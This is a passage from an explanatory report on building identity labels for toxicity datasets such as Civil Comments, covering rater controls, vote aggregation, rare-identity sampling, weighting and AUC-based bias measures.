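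The lexicon may be more useful as an aid to raters than as a replacement for them. In another experiment, at least five raters read each of 337 comments, marked the identity words and assigned them to categories. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.40 without help and 0.76 when the lexicon's matches were already highlighted. The typical time per judgement fell from 82.5 to 45.5 seconds. However, raters who see the same highlights will tend to agree even when the highlights are wrong. The only reference answers came from the unaided raters, who agreed poorly with each other, so the gain in accuracy is much less certain than the gain in speed.

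Klu and Sethi also told raters not to count pronouns, personal names or words such as "church" and "mosque" as mentions of an identity. If "she" counts as a mention of women, raters will mark far more comments as mentioning women, and many of those comments will be about one person rather than women as a group.

### How other data sets chose their lists

Yu and colleagues reviewed 492 data sets of hateful communication from papers published up to March 2022. Race was a named target in 38% of them, gender in 35% and religion in 32%, while few named age or body image. Race was the most common target in English and German data sets, gender in Spanish and French ones, and religion in Arabic and Turkish ones. Civil Comments has labels for race, gender and religion, and also for disability, which few of the reviewed data sets include. It has no label for age, body image or political affiliation.

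The list of identities affects training as well as testing. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* that classifiers trained on hate speech against some groups performed poorly on hate speech against others. The language seemed to depend more on the type of identity targeted, such as gender or race, than on the group's social power. A team that can include only a few identity labels should therefore probably cover several types of identity before adding more groups within one type.

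Designers have justified their lists in quite different ways.

| Data set | Identity labels | Basis for the list | What a label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 24 | A balance of coverage, rater accuracy and number of examples | Groups mentioned |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 50 | US hate-crime law | Groups targeted, including in supportive comments |
| ToxiGen | 13 | Minority groups | The group that a model was asked to write about |
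| TRuST | 23, plus "no target" | Earlier data sets and the number of examples | The main group targeted |

In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) started their identity list for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus from the characteristics protected by US hate-crime law, such as race, religion and disability. They listed groups under each, including dominant groups as well as those that have suffered discrimination, so researchers can, for example, compare comments about men with comments about women. Raters could also select overlapping identities.

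A list of identities based on law is easier to defend than a designer's own choice, but legislators did not write it for classifiers. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* started from European Union law and had to add women and refugees. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus also seems to have expanded beyond its legal basis. According to *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024), the public version includes age, which is not among the characteristics that Kennedy and colleagues list.

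Choosing identities by their number of examples favours groups that people already discuss a lot. Atil and colleagues, for example, separated "Chinese" from "Asian" because their data contained so many texts about Chinese people. Less-discussed groups stay in "other", where nobody can see how a classifier treats each one.

ToxiGen avoids the problem of rare groups by generating its text. According to Atil and colleagues, its creators used the language model GPT-3 to write toxic and harmless statements about each of 13 minority groups, so no rater had to identify the group each statement was about. The creators also took the toxicity label from the prompt, assuming that a toxic prompt produces toxic text. Atil and colleagues found those labels particularly noisy.

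The difference between mentions and targets matters most for finding unintended bias. The invented comment "My Muslim dentist says the council are idiots" mentions Muslims but targets the council. A researcher testing whether the word "Muslim" raises a classifier's score needs comments like this, but a scheme that records only targets would leave "Muslim" unmarked. *HateXplain* (2020), for example, asked crowd raters which groups the hateful or offensive speech targeted.

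However, the word "target" does not reliably show what raters marked. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes the labels in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus as the groups that comments target, but *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* reports that supportive comments also have these labels, and that only 48 of the corpus's about 50,000 comments have no group label. The labels are closer to a record of which groups a comment mentions, and researchers could use many of the supportive comments to check for false alarms.

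## Rater errors and how they are controlled

A rater can get a label wrong by clicking the wrong box, misreading the comment, not knowing what a word means, or answering at random to earn money faster. Designers try to limit these errors by testing raters before and during the work, removing those who seem careless, and combining several raters' answers to each question.

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017) describes a typical set of controls. The researchers, from the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, asked raters whether comments from Wikipedia's talk pages contained a personal attack. They tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement among raters. The raters worked through CrowdFlower (later renamed Figure Eight), which Jigsaw also used for Civil Comments.

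### Tests before and during the work

Each rater first had to get at least 70% on a test of ten questions, drawn at random from a pool balanced between attacks and harmless comments. A rater who guesses has about a 17% chance of passing, and so does one who labels every comment harmless. If the questions had instead been drawn from randomly chosen Wikipedia comments, only 0.9% of which were attacks, a rater who labelled everything harmless would almost always pass. A competent rater who is right 80% of the time still has a 12% chance of failing.

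For raters who passed the entry test, about one in ten comments during the job was a hidden test question. They lost the job if their accuracy fell below 70%. Someone who passed the entry test by guessing and kept guessing would see about 50 hidden questions in 500 comments, and would have about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 70% of them right. The drawback is that raters spend a tenth of their work on comments whose answers the researchers already know.

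Hidden test questions may also explain why thousands of people rated a few of the Civil Comments. If every rater's test questions come from the same small set, the comments in that set receive far more ratings than the others.

The tests removed only about the worst 2% of Wulczyn and colleagues' raters, so either most raters were competent or the questions were easy. The researchers then deleted contradictory answers, where a rater had labelled the same comment both "attack" and "not an attack", and dropped comments that most raters flagged as not being in English. The final set has 115,737 comments, each labelled by about ten of the 4,053 raters.

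Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement, was 0.45. The formula is:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters judge 1,000 comments. Both mark the same 10 as attacks, and each marks another 10 that the other leaves unmarked. They agree on 98% of the comments, but alpha is just 0.49 (1 − 2/3.9), because two raters who each marked 2% of comments at random would disagree on only 3.9% of them. Alpha also can't reveal errors that raters share, such as a coded insult that everyone misses, since these count as agreement.

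### Removing careless raters

Researchers without test questions often try to remove careless raters by excluding those who disagree most with everyone else. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested this method on two data sets whose original researchers had already identified the "spammers", or raters who failed quality checks. In one, 123 people rated the same 350 items for harmful language, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 crowd workers answered 16 questions about their experiences of crowd work, and 40 were spammers.

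Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by three common measures of reliability and removed the lowest-scoring first. On the harmful-language data, two of the measures did slightly better than assuming that nobody was a spammer, with the best results from removing 2–4% of raters. On the survey data, none ever beat that assumption. Removing more than about 5% tended to push the average answers away from those of the honest raters.

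The measures failed partly because they rely on spammers answering at random. Most of the real spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. In Civil Comments, a rater who always chose "not toxic" would match the final label on about 92% of comments. A conscientious rater who is quick to see rudeness might match it less often and be removed instead. Test questions balanced between toxic and non-toxic comments should catch the rater who always chooses "not toxic" much more reliably than a comparison with the crowd does.

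### Do test questions punish dissent?

A test question needs a correct answer, but a descriptive guideline asks raters for their own view, so a rater who disagrees with the answer key may just have a different opinion.

If four of the ten entry questions are contested, an attentive rater who gets the clear questions right 95% of the time but agrees with the answer key on only a quarter of the contested ones would fail the test 44% of the time. If all ten questions were clear, the same rater would fail about once in a thousand attempts.

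In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023), 109 raters judged whether tweets to women in public life were hate speech, and their answers were compared with experts' labels. On average, left-leaning raters matched the experts 70% of the time, right-leaning raters 63% and centrists 58%. The average centrist and the average right-leaning rater would therefore have failed a test that used the experts' labels as its answer key and had a 70% pass mark.

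Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine people who work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdsourcing platform. One called being subjective "a big no-no" because some clients refuse to pay for it. Another followed the client's rules on what counts as hate speech even when she disagreed with them. This suggests that the share of raters Wulczyn and colleagues removed, 2%, is a poor measure of how much dissent a test suppresses, since the other 98% may have learned which opinions clients will pay for.

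Filtering raters by agreement can remove more people from one political group than another. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) used CrowdTruth, which scores raters by their agreement with others. It is one of the three measures that Fleisig and colleagues tested. On one toxicity data set, the filter removed 12 Republicans, 3 Democrats and 2 independents, and agreement among the remaining Republicans, measured by alpha, rose from 0.19 to 0.31. On another, it removed eight or nine people from each group. This is weak evidence of a political slant, because the counts are small and depend on how many raters of each party took part. The rise in agreement isn't evidence of better labels, because the filter removes disagreement by design.

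Testing raters on contested questions does seem to risk excluding people who simply disagree, but that isn't a reason to stop testing. Leaving ambiguous comments out of the test, as Goyal and colleagues did, should protect most dissenters. Test questions about identity are also easier to defend than those about toxicity, because whether a comment mentions Muslims usually has a correct answer, whatever the rater thinks of the comment. However, a rater who passes an easy test by spotting blatant insults may still miss every coded one.

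### What voting can and cannot repair

Suppose each rater independently has some chance of noticing that a comment refers to a group. The table shows how often a majority notices.

| Chance for one rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 9 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

Majority voting is very good at removing isolated mistakes, such as a wrong click by a rater who is usually right. But if most raters would miss a reference, such as a coded slur that only 40% of them know, the majority vote misses it more often than a single rater would, and adding raters makes the label more likely to be wrong. The fractional label avoids this problem because it settles near 0.4 as raters are added, instead of falling to zero.

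Requiring only two "yes" answers out of five, rather than a majority, also raises the chance of catching the slur from 32% to 66%. However, it produces more false labels. If each rater wrongly marks 1% of comments, independently of the others, the two-vote rule wrongly labels about 0.1% of comments, compared with 0.001% for a majority.

These calculations assume that raters make mistakes independently, which is often untrue. An average detection rate of 60% could mean that every rater notices the same 60% of the references and misses the rest. A majority vote would then detect only 60% of them, however many raters the team hires.

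Wulczyn and colleagues chose ten raters per comment after testing how much each extra rater added. They had 20 people rate each of 8,000 comments, and used up to ten of them to predict the majority view of ten others. For pairs of comments in which the ten others had called only one an attack, they measured how often the predicting raters ranked that comment higher. The figure was 88.5% for a single rater, 95.5% for three, 97.1% for five and 98.5% for ten, so most of the gain came from the first few raters. However, both groups came from the same pool of raters, so a misreading shared by the whole pool was counted as correct.

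### Estimating each rater's reliability

Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that a majority vote gives careful and careless raters the same weight. The best-known alternative dates from 1979, when Dawid and Skene wanted to infer patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Their method estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake and weights the answers accordingly.

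The Dawid-Skene model gives every rater a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix. For a yes-or-no identity label, it comes down to two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real mentions that the rater marks, and specificity is the share of other comments that the rater correctly leaves unmarked. Given these numbers, the probability that the true label is k follows from Bayes' rule:

P(k given all the answers) ∝ P(k) × P(rater 1's answer given k) × P(rater 2's answer given k) × …

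P(k) is how common label k is overall. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results for all possible labels to add up to 1.

For example, suppose 5% of comments mention disabled people. Anna has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, while Ben and Carl rush and have a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 95%. If only Anna marks a comment as a mention, the majority label is "no mention". In the model, however, the odds of a mention are (0.05/0.95) × (0.90/0.01) × (0.70/0.95)², or about 2.6 to 1, which is a probability of 72%. Ben and Carl's answers are weak evidence against a mention because they would probably have missed one anyway.

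Nobody knows these error rates in advance, so the method usually starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and measuring each rater against it. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the labels, uses the new labels to recalculate the error rates, and repeats this until the numbers barely change. This can identify Anna as reliable without any test questions.

Modelling each rater's errors works less well for rare identities, because it requires enough data on every rater. Identity raters for Civil Comments gave an average of about 566 ratings each. If 0.3% of comments mention an identity, a rater with that many ratings would have seen fewer than two such comments on average, which is far too few to estimate the rater's sensitivity to that identity.

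The model also assumes that raters' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. If most raters miss the same coded slurs, that assumption fails, and the model treats a rater who recognises them as prone to false alarms and gives that rater less weight. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) adds that the model ignores the difficulty of individual items, so it gives a rater the same chance of catching "Muslims" as of catching an obscure nickname for them.

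Combining ratings can also lose the views of a minority of raters. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, 20% of whom belonged to a minority group that held a different view on some items. Each item had five ratings, so minority raters outnumber the others on only about 6% of items. Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model and three other methods recovered the majority group's answers well, but lost more of the minority group's answers as the share of disputed items grew.

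Ivey and colleagues' own model, also called NUTMEG, estimates a separate true answer for each group and still treats deviations within a group as errors. It recovered most of the true answers for both groups, but was less accurate for the minority because some items had too few minority raters to distinguish dissent from error. It looks like a good method where groups of raters differ consistently, but it requires data on each rater's group, which Jigsaw did not document.

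### Errors vary by question and identity

A rater's accuracy can differ greatly between questions, and an overall figure doesn't show this. The students who labelled TRuST agreed better on the target group (alpha 0.66) than on toxicity (0.56). Atil and colleagues compare these results with earlier data sets, three of which had alphas of 0.46 to 0.64 for toxicity and one of which had 0.50 for the target group. When the students marked the words that made a text toxic, alpha was 0.55, though only three of the six students were still available by then.

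Finer questions can be much harder for raters. In Hettiachchi and colleagues' study, agreement between raters (alpha) was about 0.15 when they chose between "hate speech" and "not hate speech", and 0.09 when they also had to choose the type. For tweets that experts had classed as threats or violent abuse, raters chose that category in only 9 of 38 answers.

Accuracy may also depend on which group a comment mentions. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues looked for such differences among 8,034 of Jigsaw's toxicity raters, each of whom had judged at least ten comments. They evaluated each rater as they would a classifier, comparing the rater's answers with the crowd's combined label. For each of 17 identities, they measured how well the rater separated toxic from non-toxic comments, both among comments that mention the identity and between those comments and ones that don't. They then clustered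 raters with similar results into six groups.

The largest cluster, with 48% of the raters, matched the crowd fairly well for most identities, and the second largest, with 25%, matched it best. A third cluster, with 13% (1,044 people), matched it poorly for all identities. The other three clusters, with 3–6% of the raters each, mostly matched it well, but one did much worse on comments about mental illness, one on comments about women and one on comments about Buddhists.

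The study can't show that the people in the small clusters were biased against those groups. Raters were scored against the crowd's aggregate label, so a rater who notices sexism that most people miss gets a low score for comments about women, just like one who overlooks obvious sexism. Each rater's own answer also counted towards that label, and made up a quarter of it where a comment had four raters. Many raters had seen no suitable comments for some identities, and the researchers filled those gaps with averages. For a group as rarely mentioned as Buddhists, a drop in score may come from only a handful of comments. The clusters do suggest that a single reliability score per rater can hide a weakness on one identity.

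### When an identity is rare

When an identity is rare, its label can be accurate across all comments and still be wrong for most of the comments that receive it. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 comments, for a rare identity and a more common one, if the final identity labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% after all the controls.

| | 0.3% mention the group | 5% mention the group |
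|---|---|---|
| Comments that mention it | 300 | 5,000 |
| Correctly labelled as mentions | 270 | 4,500 |
| Wrongly labelled as mentions | 997 | 950 |
| Share of these labels that are right | 21% | 83% |

The number of false marks is almost the same in both cases, because almost none of the comments mention the group. For the rare identity, false marks far outnumber real mentions.

Suppose that 25% of the comments that really mention the group are toxic, compared with 8% of the others. If the errors are unrelated to toxicity, about 12% of the comments labelled with the rare identity are toxic (0.21 × 25% + 0.79 × 8%), compared with about 22% for the common identity. A researcher would wrongly conclude that comments about the rare group are hardly more toxic than the rest.

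The same dilution makes unintended bias look smaller than it is. If a classifier wrongly flags 30% of the harmless comments that mention the rare group and 5% of other harmless comments, its measured false-positive rate on comments labelled as mentioning the group is only about 10%.

Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even if raters found all 300 mentions, only 23% of the labels would be right. To match the 83% achieved for the common identity, raters would need a specificity of about 99.94%. Enrichment, which means choosing comments that a model or word list has flagged as likely mentions, helps by making the identity less rare among the comments raters see.

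Majority voting can provide that specificity if the raters' errors are independent. With five independent raters who each had the error rates in the example, over 99% of the majority's labels would be right. The false marks that remain after a vote are those that many raters agree on, such as marking a comment about a Sikh man in a turban as being about Muslims.

In Civil Comments, specificity must be above 99% for at least some rare identities. Only 1,291 of the roughly 405,000 training comments that went to identity raters (0.3%) are labelled as mentioning heterosexual people, whereas a specificity of 99% would have produced about 4,000 false labels alone. A specificity of 99.85% would be consistent with that count, but almost half of the "heterosexual" labels would still be wrong.

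### Measuring fairness with unreliable group labels

Researchers in other fields have the same problem when they test whether an algorithm is fair to groups whose membership they know only roughly. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* that a classifier that meets a fairness target on the labelled group misses it on the true group by at most the total variation distance between the two groups. This distance is the largest possible difference between the share of one group that has some property and the share of the other that has it.

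When the labelled group is the same size as the true group, the distance is at most the share of true members that the labels miss. This limit doesn't apply to the rare identity, even though the labels miss only 10% of its members, because the labelled group is four times too big. The distance there could be as high as 79 percentage points, a limit too weak to be useful. For the common identity, the limit is about 17 points.

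Poor group labels also undermine attempts to train a fairer classifier. In *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly changed up to half of the group labels in data on incomes and on deepfake images, then applied existing methods meant to make a classifier perform equally well for all groups. The more labels they changed, the further the groups' results were from the overall result. They propose training the classifier against the worst case within a set distance of the recorded groups, which requires an estimate of how inaccurate the labels are.

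Errors in the toxicity labels also affect results, and the effect seems larger for small groups. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, flipped labels at random in five data sets, including the toxicity labels of Civil Comments. They checked how well a model's predicted probabilities matched the labels in the largest and smallest groups. The results changed more for the smallest group in every data set. Random flips probably understate the effect, since real raters' errors may concentrate on particular groups.

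Skipping the cut-off loses less information. In *De-Biasing the Bias*, Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) studied medical algorithms for cases where a patient's race must be estimated from their surname and address. They count a patient with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black patient. Similarly, a comment with a fractional label of 0.3 for "transgender" could count as 0.3 of a comment in that group. However, a share of raters is not quite a probability, because a comment gets a zero if every rater misses the reference.

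Wastvedt and colleagues show that the resulting estimate is reliable if errors in group membership are small or largely unrelated to the outcomes under study. The second condition probably fails for comments. Raters and classifiers both react to the word "gay", so the mentions that raters miss, such as "same-sex marriage", are probably ones the classifier handles well. Missing them makes the classifier look more biased than it is across all mentions, while marking identities that a comment doesn't mention makes it look less biased. Wastvedt and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation for a range of plausible errors and reporting the range of results.

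A team with some money left could instead have experts check a few hundred of the labels. If the errors are unrelated to toxicity, a simple correction is:

true rate = background rate + (measured rate − background rate) / share of labels that are right

For the rare identity, this gives 8% + (11.6% − 8%) / 0.213, which recovers the true 25%. But dividing by 0.213 makes any random error in the measured gap almost five times as large. The team would need roughly 22 times as many labelled comments to get the same precision as with perfect labels.

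## Finding comments that mention rare identities

A team that rates randomly chosen comments will spend most of its money on comments that mention none of the groups it wants to study. If a share f of comments mention a group, the team must rate 500/f comments on average to find 500 that mention it. According to Marchiori Manerba and colleagues, identities counted as relevant in Civil Comments if they appeared in more than 500 comments. The last column of the table assumes 6.4 identity ratings per comment, the average in the Civil Comments training data.

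| Share of comments that mention the group | Random comments needed for 500 mentions | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 64,000 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 320,000 |
| 0.3% | 167,000 | 1.1 million |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 3.2 million |
| 0.02% | 2.5 million | 16 million |

Jigsaw's raters gave about 2.6 million identity ratings for the training data, which would not have been enough for a group mentioned in one comment in a thousand. If a group were mentioned in 0.02% of comments, the whole archive of 2 million comments would contain only about 400 mentions. The table shows how many comments a team needs to reach 500 mentions on average; for a 95% chance of reaching 500, it needs about 8% more. The same raters can look for every identity at once, so the number of comments they must rate depends on the rarest identity on the list.

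### Jigsaw's two halves

Jigsaw chose roughly half of the comments for identity labelling at random. It chose the rest by using word matching and model predictions to find comments likely to mention an identity. Borkan and colleagues explain that Jigsaw trained the models on raters' answers from earlier rounds of identity labelling.

The stated aim of enrichment was for raters to see identity content frequently. It achieved this for identities overall, but not for each one. About 13% of the roughly 405,000 training comments that went to identity raters are labelled as mentioning women, but only 0.6% are labelled as mentioning transgender people. Only about one in 300 comments in this enriched sample is labelled as mentioning heterosexual people. Such mentions are presumably even rarer in the random half, but Borkan and colleagues give no separate counts for it.

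### Why raters miss rare mentions

People searching for something rare often miss it when it appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly with images. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

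The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence before saying "yes" when "yes" is rarely correct. This is sensible for a rater who wants to be right as often as possible, because if 0.3% of comments mention a group, someone who always answers "no" is right 99.7% of the time.

Boredom may matter more. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. In the majority of the analyses, mind wandering could explain most of the difference in accuracy between the groups, which surprised the researchers.

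Hiring more raters may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting increases errors when most raters are wrong, as with the coded slur that only 40% of raters recognise.

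Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform for labelling medical images. A third of the images were test images, and participants learned the correct answer after each of these. A fifth of the other images showed cancerous cells. When half of the test images showed cancerous cells instead of a fifth, participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images but raised more false alarms.

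Another remedy was to ask for a probability instead of "yes" or "no", and then to correct the answers with the formula:

log-odds of corrected probability = α × log-odds of original probability + β

The values of α and β come from the test images, whose answers are known. If both were 1, a crowd average of 0.35 would become 0.59 and cross the 0.5 cut-off. When nine raters judged each image and 20% of the test images showed cancerous cells, yes-or-no votes missed 28% of cancerous cells. Correcting each rater's probabilities and then the crowd's average cut this to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of the non-cancerous images. Correcting only the individual raters' probabilities increased the misses.

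Jigsaw could in principle use identity test questions to apply such a correction to its fractional labels. But with a false-alarm rate of 3%, false marks for a rare identity would far outnumber correct ones.

None of these experiments used text. I expect the effect to be largest for indirect mentions of an identity, because most raters will probably notice the word "Muslims" even after reading 300 comments about parking.

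Enrichment should help if boredom is the main cause, since varied comments give raters more to do, but it may not help much with the rarest identities. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies. One added common targets in the hope that people would notice the rare ones too. It failed, which suggests that seeing many comments about women won't make raters better at spotting the few about Buddhists. The only remedy that worked added bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

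### What enrichment leaves out

Enriching a sample with a word list leaves indirect mentions such as "same-sex marriage" as rare as before. A model can learn some indirect phrases, but only if raters marked them in earlier rounds. If the first raters missed that "he's off his meds again" refers to mental illness, the model will learn that the phrase doesn't mention an identity and will tend not to select similar comments for the next round.

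*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* tried to find a wider range of hate speech without a word list. The researchers trained five kinds of classifier on five earlier data sets and ran them all on a large random sample of tweets. They kept every tweet that at least one classifier scored above a threshold and sent a random sample of these to raters. Taking only the highest-scoring tweets had produced less variety.

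Raters judged 14.1% of the selected tweets hateful, compared with at most a few per cent in a random sample. For every 100 hateful tweets with a known hate word, there were 14.6 without one. The best earlier data set in the comparison, which mixed random and keyword sampling, had 10.4, and those collected only by searching for hate words had none by definition.

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* therefore shows that model-based selection can find some of what a word list misses. The paper can't show how much this selection still misses, because nobody rated the tweets below the threshold. The classifiers used for selection were trained on data sets built largely with keywords, and such classifiers are poor at finding hate without hate words. In the final test set, a classifier based on the language model BERT found 65 of 119 hateful tweets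 with hate words but only 4 of 15 without them.

### Correcting the sample with weights

Enrichment also changes the make-up of the sample. Suppose an archive has 81,000 comments and a word list flags 1,000 of them. A team rates all the flagged comments and a random eighth of the rest. To correct for the over-representation of flagged comments, the team weights each comment by 1 divided by its chance of selection, so each unflagged comment in the sample counts as eight.

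| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in the archive | 1,000 | 80,000 | 81,000 |
| Comments rated | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Rated comments that mention the group | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| Of these, toxic | 60 | 1 | 61 |
| Weight | 1 | 8 | |
| Weighted mentions | 200 | 80 | 280 |
| Weighted toxic mentions | 60 | 8 | 68 |

Without weights, 1.9% of comments appear to mention the group, and 29% of those mentions are toxic. With weights, the figures are 0.35% and 24%. Weighting also raises indirect mentions, which the word list didn't flag, from 5% to 29% of all mentions.

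The weighted figures are right on average, but they depend heavily on the ten unflagged mentions. If two of those happened to be toxic instead of one, the estimated toxic share would rise from 24% to 27%. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted comments that would give the same precision is:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

For the 210 mentions, this is 280² / (200 × 1² + 10 × 8²), or about 93. A random sample of 11,000 comments would have contained only about 38 mentions, so enrichment is still worthwhile. However, weights don't add indirect mentions to the data, so a researcher studying how a classifier handles them still has only ten examples.

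Jigsaw's design suits this correction quite well. If Jigsaw drew the random half from the whole archive, every comment had at least a one-in-eight chance of selection, so no weight would need to exceed about eight. But neither Borkan and colleagues nor Marchiori Manerba and colleagues give the word list, model scores or threshold used to select the other half. Sources also give different sample sizes, and the Jigsaw slides hosted by Data Council give yet another, about 360,000.

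A researcher could estimate the missing selection probabilities, because the data include the number of identity raters for every comment. If 90% of comments containing "Buddhist" and 15% of comments with no identity word went to identity raters, the weights would be about 1.1 and 6.7. This works only if comments that share a word had similar chances of selection, and Jigsaw's model may have scored them very differently.

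Weighting cannot correct for comments that had no chance of being selected. The information-retrieval data set excluded tweets that every classifier scored below the threshold, so the tweets in it cannot be weighted to represent the excluded ones.

Some studies don't need a sample that represents the whole site. Goyal and colleagues built a sample of 25,500 Civil Comments, with 8,500 for each of their two identity groups and 8,500 that mentioned neither. To protect raters, they limited comments with a Perspective score above 0.6 to 30% of the sample. The share of toxic comments in the sample therefore doesn't reflect the share on the site, but this hardly matters for comparing groups of raters who all judged the same comments.

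### How sampling shaped abuse data sets

Researchers in this field commonly select comments by keyword. Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 hate speech data sets and found that 73 were collected by searching for keywords, 26 by taking posts from particular pages or forums, 25 by following particular users, and 7 by using scores from a model. Some data sets combined several methods.

The best-known example of the damage this can do is a set of about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that its search terms had brought in many sexist tweets about women as football commentators. "Commentator" was the word most strongly associated with abuse, and "football" came third. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the data and tested it on 500 other tweets containing "football" or "sport". It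 classified 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were.

Two users had also written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one user had written 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising their style. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author. This isn't possible with Civil Comments because the archive has no user ids.

The same problem affects identity words. In another data set built by selective sampling, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. A classifier trained on that data set would probably learn the kind of unintended bias that Jigsaw created its identity labels to detect.

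Harmless comments can be unrepresentative as well. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) found that the harmless comments in Jigsaw's earlier Wikipedia data are skewed towards topics specific to Wikipedia. A classifier trained on them learns from fewer examples of ordinary, harmless talk about other subjects.

Wiegand and colleagues also compared six data sets and found that classifiers trained on the more selectively sampled ones did poorly on other data. But the data sets came from different websites, which could explain some of the difference. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, avoided this problem by drawing different samples of 20,000 comments from the same source. In Civil Comments, 8.1% of a random sample was toxic, compared with 9.3% of comments chosen with a broad list of topic words such as "immigration" and "muslim", and 13.6% of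 comments containing "Trump". In the Wikipedia data, choosing by topic words lowered the toxic share from 9.5% to 6.2%.

Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method. This conclusion weakens the comparison between data sets but not the football result, which came from a single classifier's errors on ordinary tweets. It also means a designer can't assume enrichment always makes a sample more toxic.

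### Random samples and reused data

One recent alternative is to label a very large random sample. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three raters judged every tweet. Only 0.7% were hateful on average, so 720,000 judgements produced about 1,700 hateful tweets. In the Kenyan sample, 0.2% were hateful, or about 40 tweets. Hate based on disability, age or caste was so rare that the researchers put these targets into an "other" category.

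Existing classifiers scored much lower on this sample than on earlier academic data sets. Their average precision, which summarises how well they rank hateful posts above the rest, was 9.4%, compared with 40% on the earlier sets. Part of that drop occurs because average precision depends on how common hate is. Random guessing would score about 0.7% on these tweets but 14% on a data set where 14% of posts are hateful. Still, the low figure is closer to what a moderator would experience, since moderators also have to find a few hateful posts among many harmless ones.

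Other teams reuse existing collections of comments, as Pachinger and colleagues did in 2025 and TRuST did the same year. Reuse avoids another search for rare groups, but the selection rules of the old data sets still limit which comments the new one can contain. Merging several collections, as TRuST did, would make it very hard to work out any particular text's chance of being included.

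## How many examples each identity needs

If a test set has only a few comments about a group, the measured bias depends heavily on which comments happened to be in it. The number needed varies with the measure of bias.

### Three measures of bias

Borkan and colleagues based their measures on the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, which is useful because websites choose their own.

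They calculate it for three different pairings of comments:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group. A low value means that the classifier is bad at telling them apart.
- **BPSN AUC** ("background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic) compares toxic comments from the background with harmless comments about the group. A low value means that harmless comments about the group score too high, which leads to false alarms.
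- **BNSP AUC** ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmless comments from the background with toxic comments about the group. A low value means that toxic comments about the group score too low, so a website will miss them.

The formula is the same for all three:

AUC = (pairs where the toxic comment scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / (toxic comments × harmless comments)

Suppose a classifier gives twelve comments these scores:

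| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Mentions the group | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 | 0.75, 0.90 |

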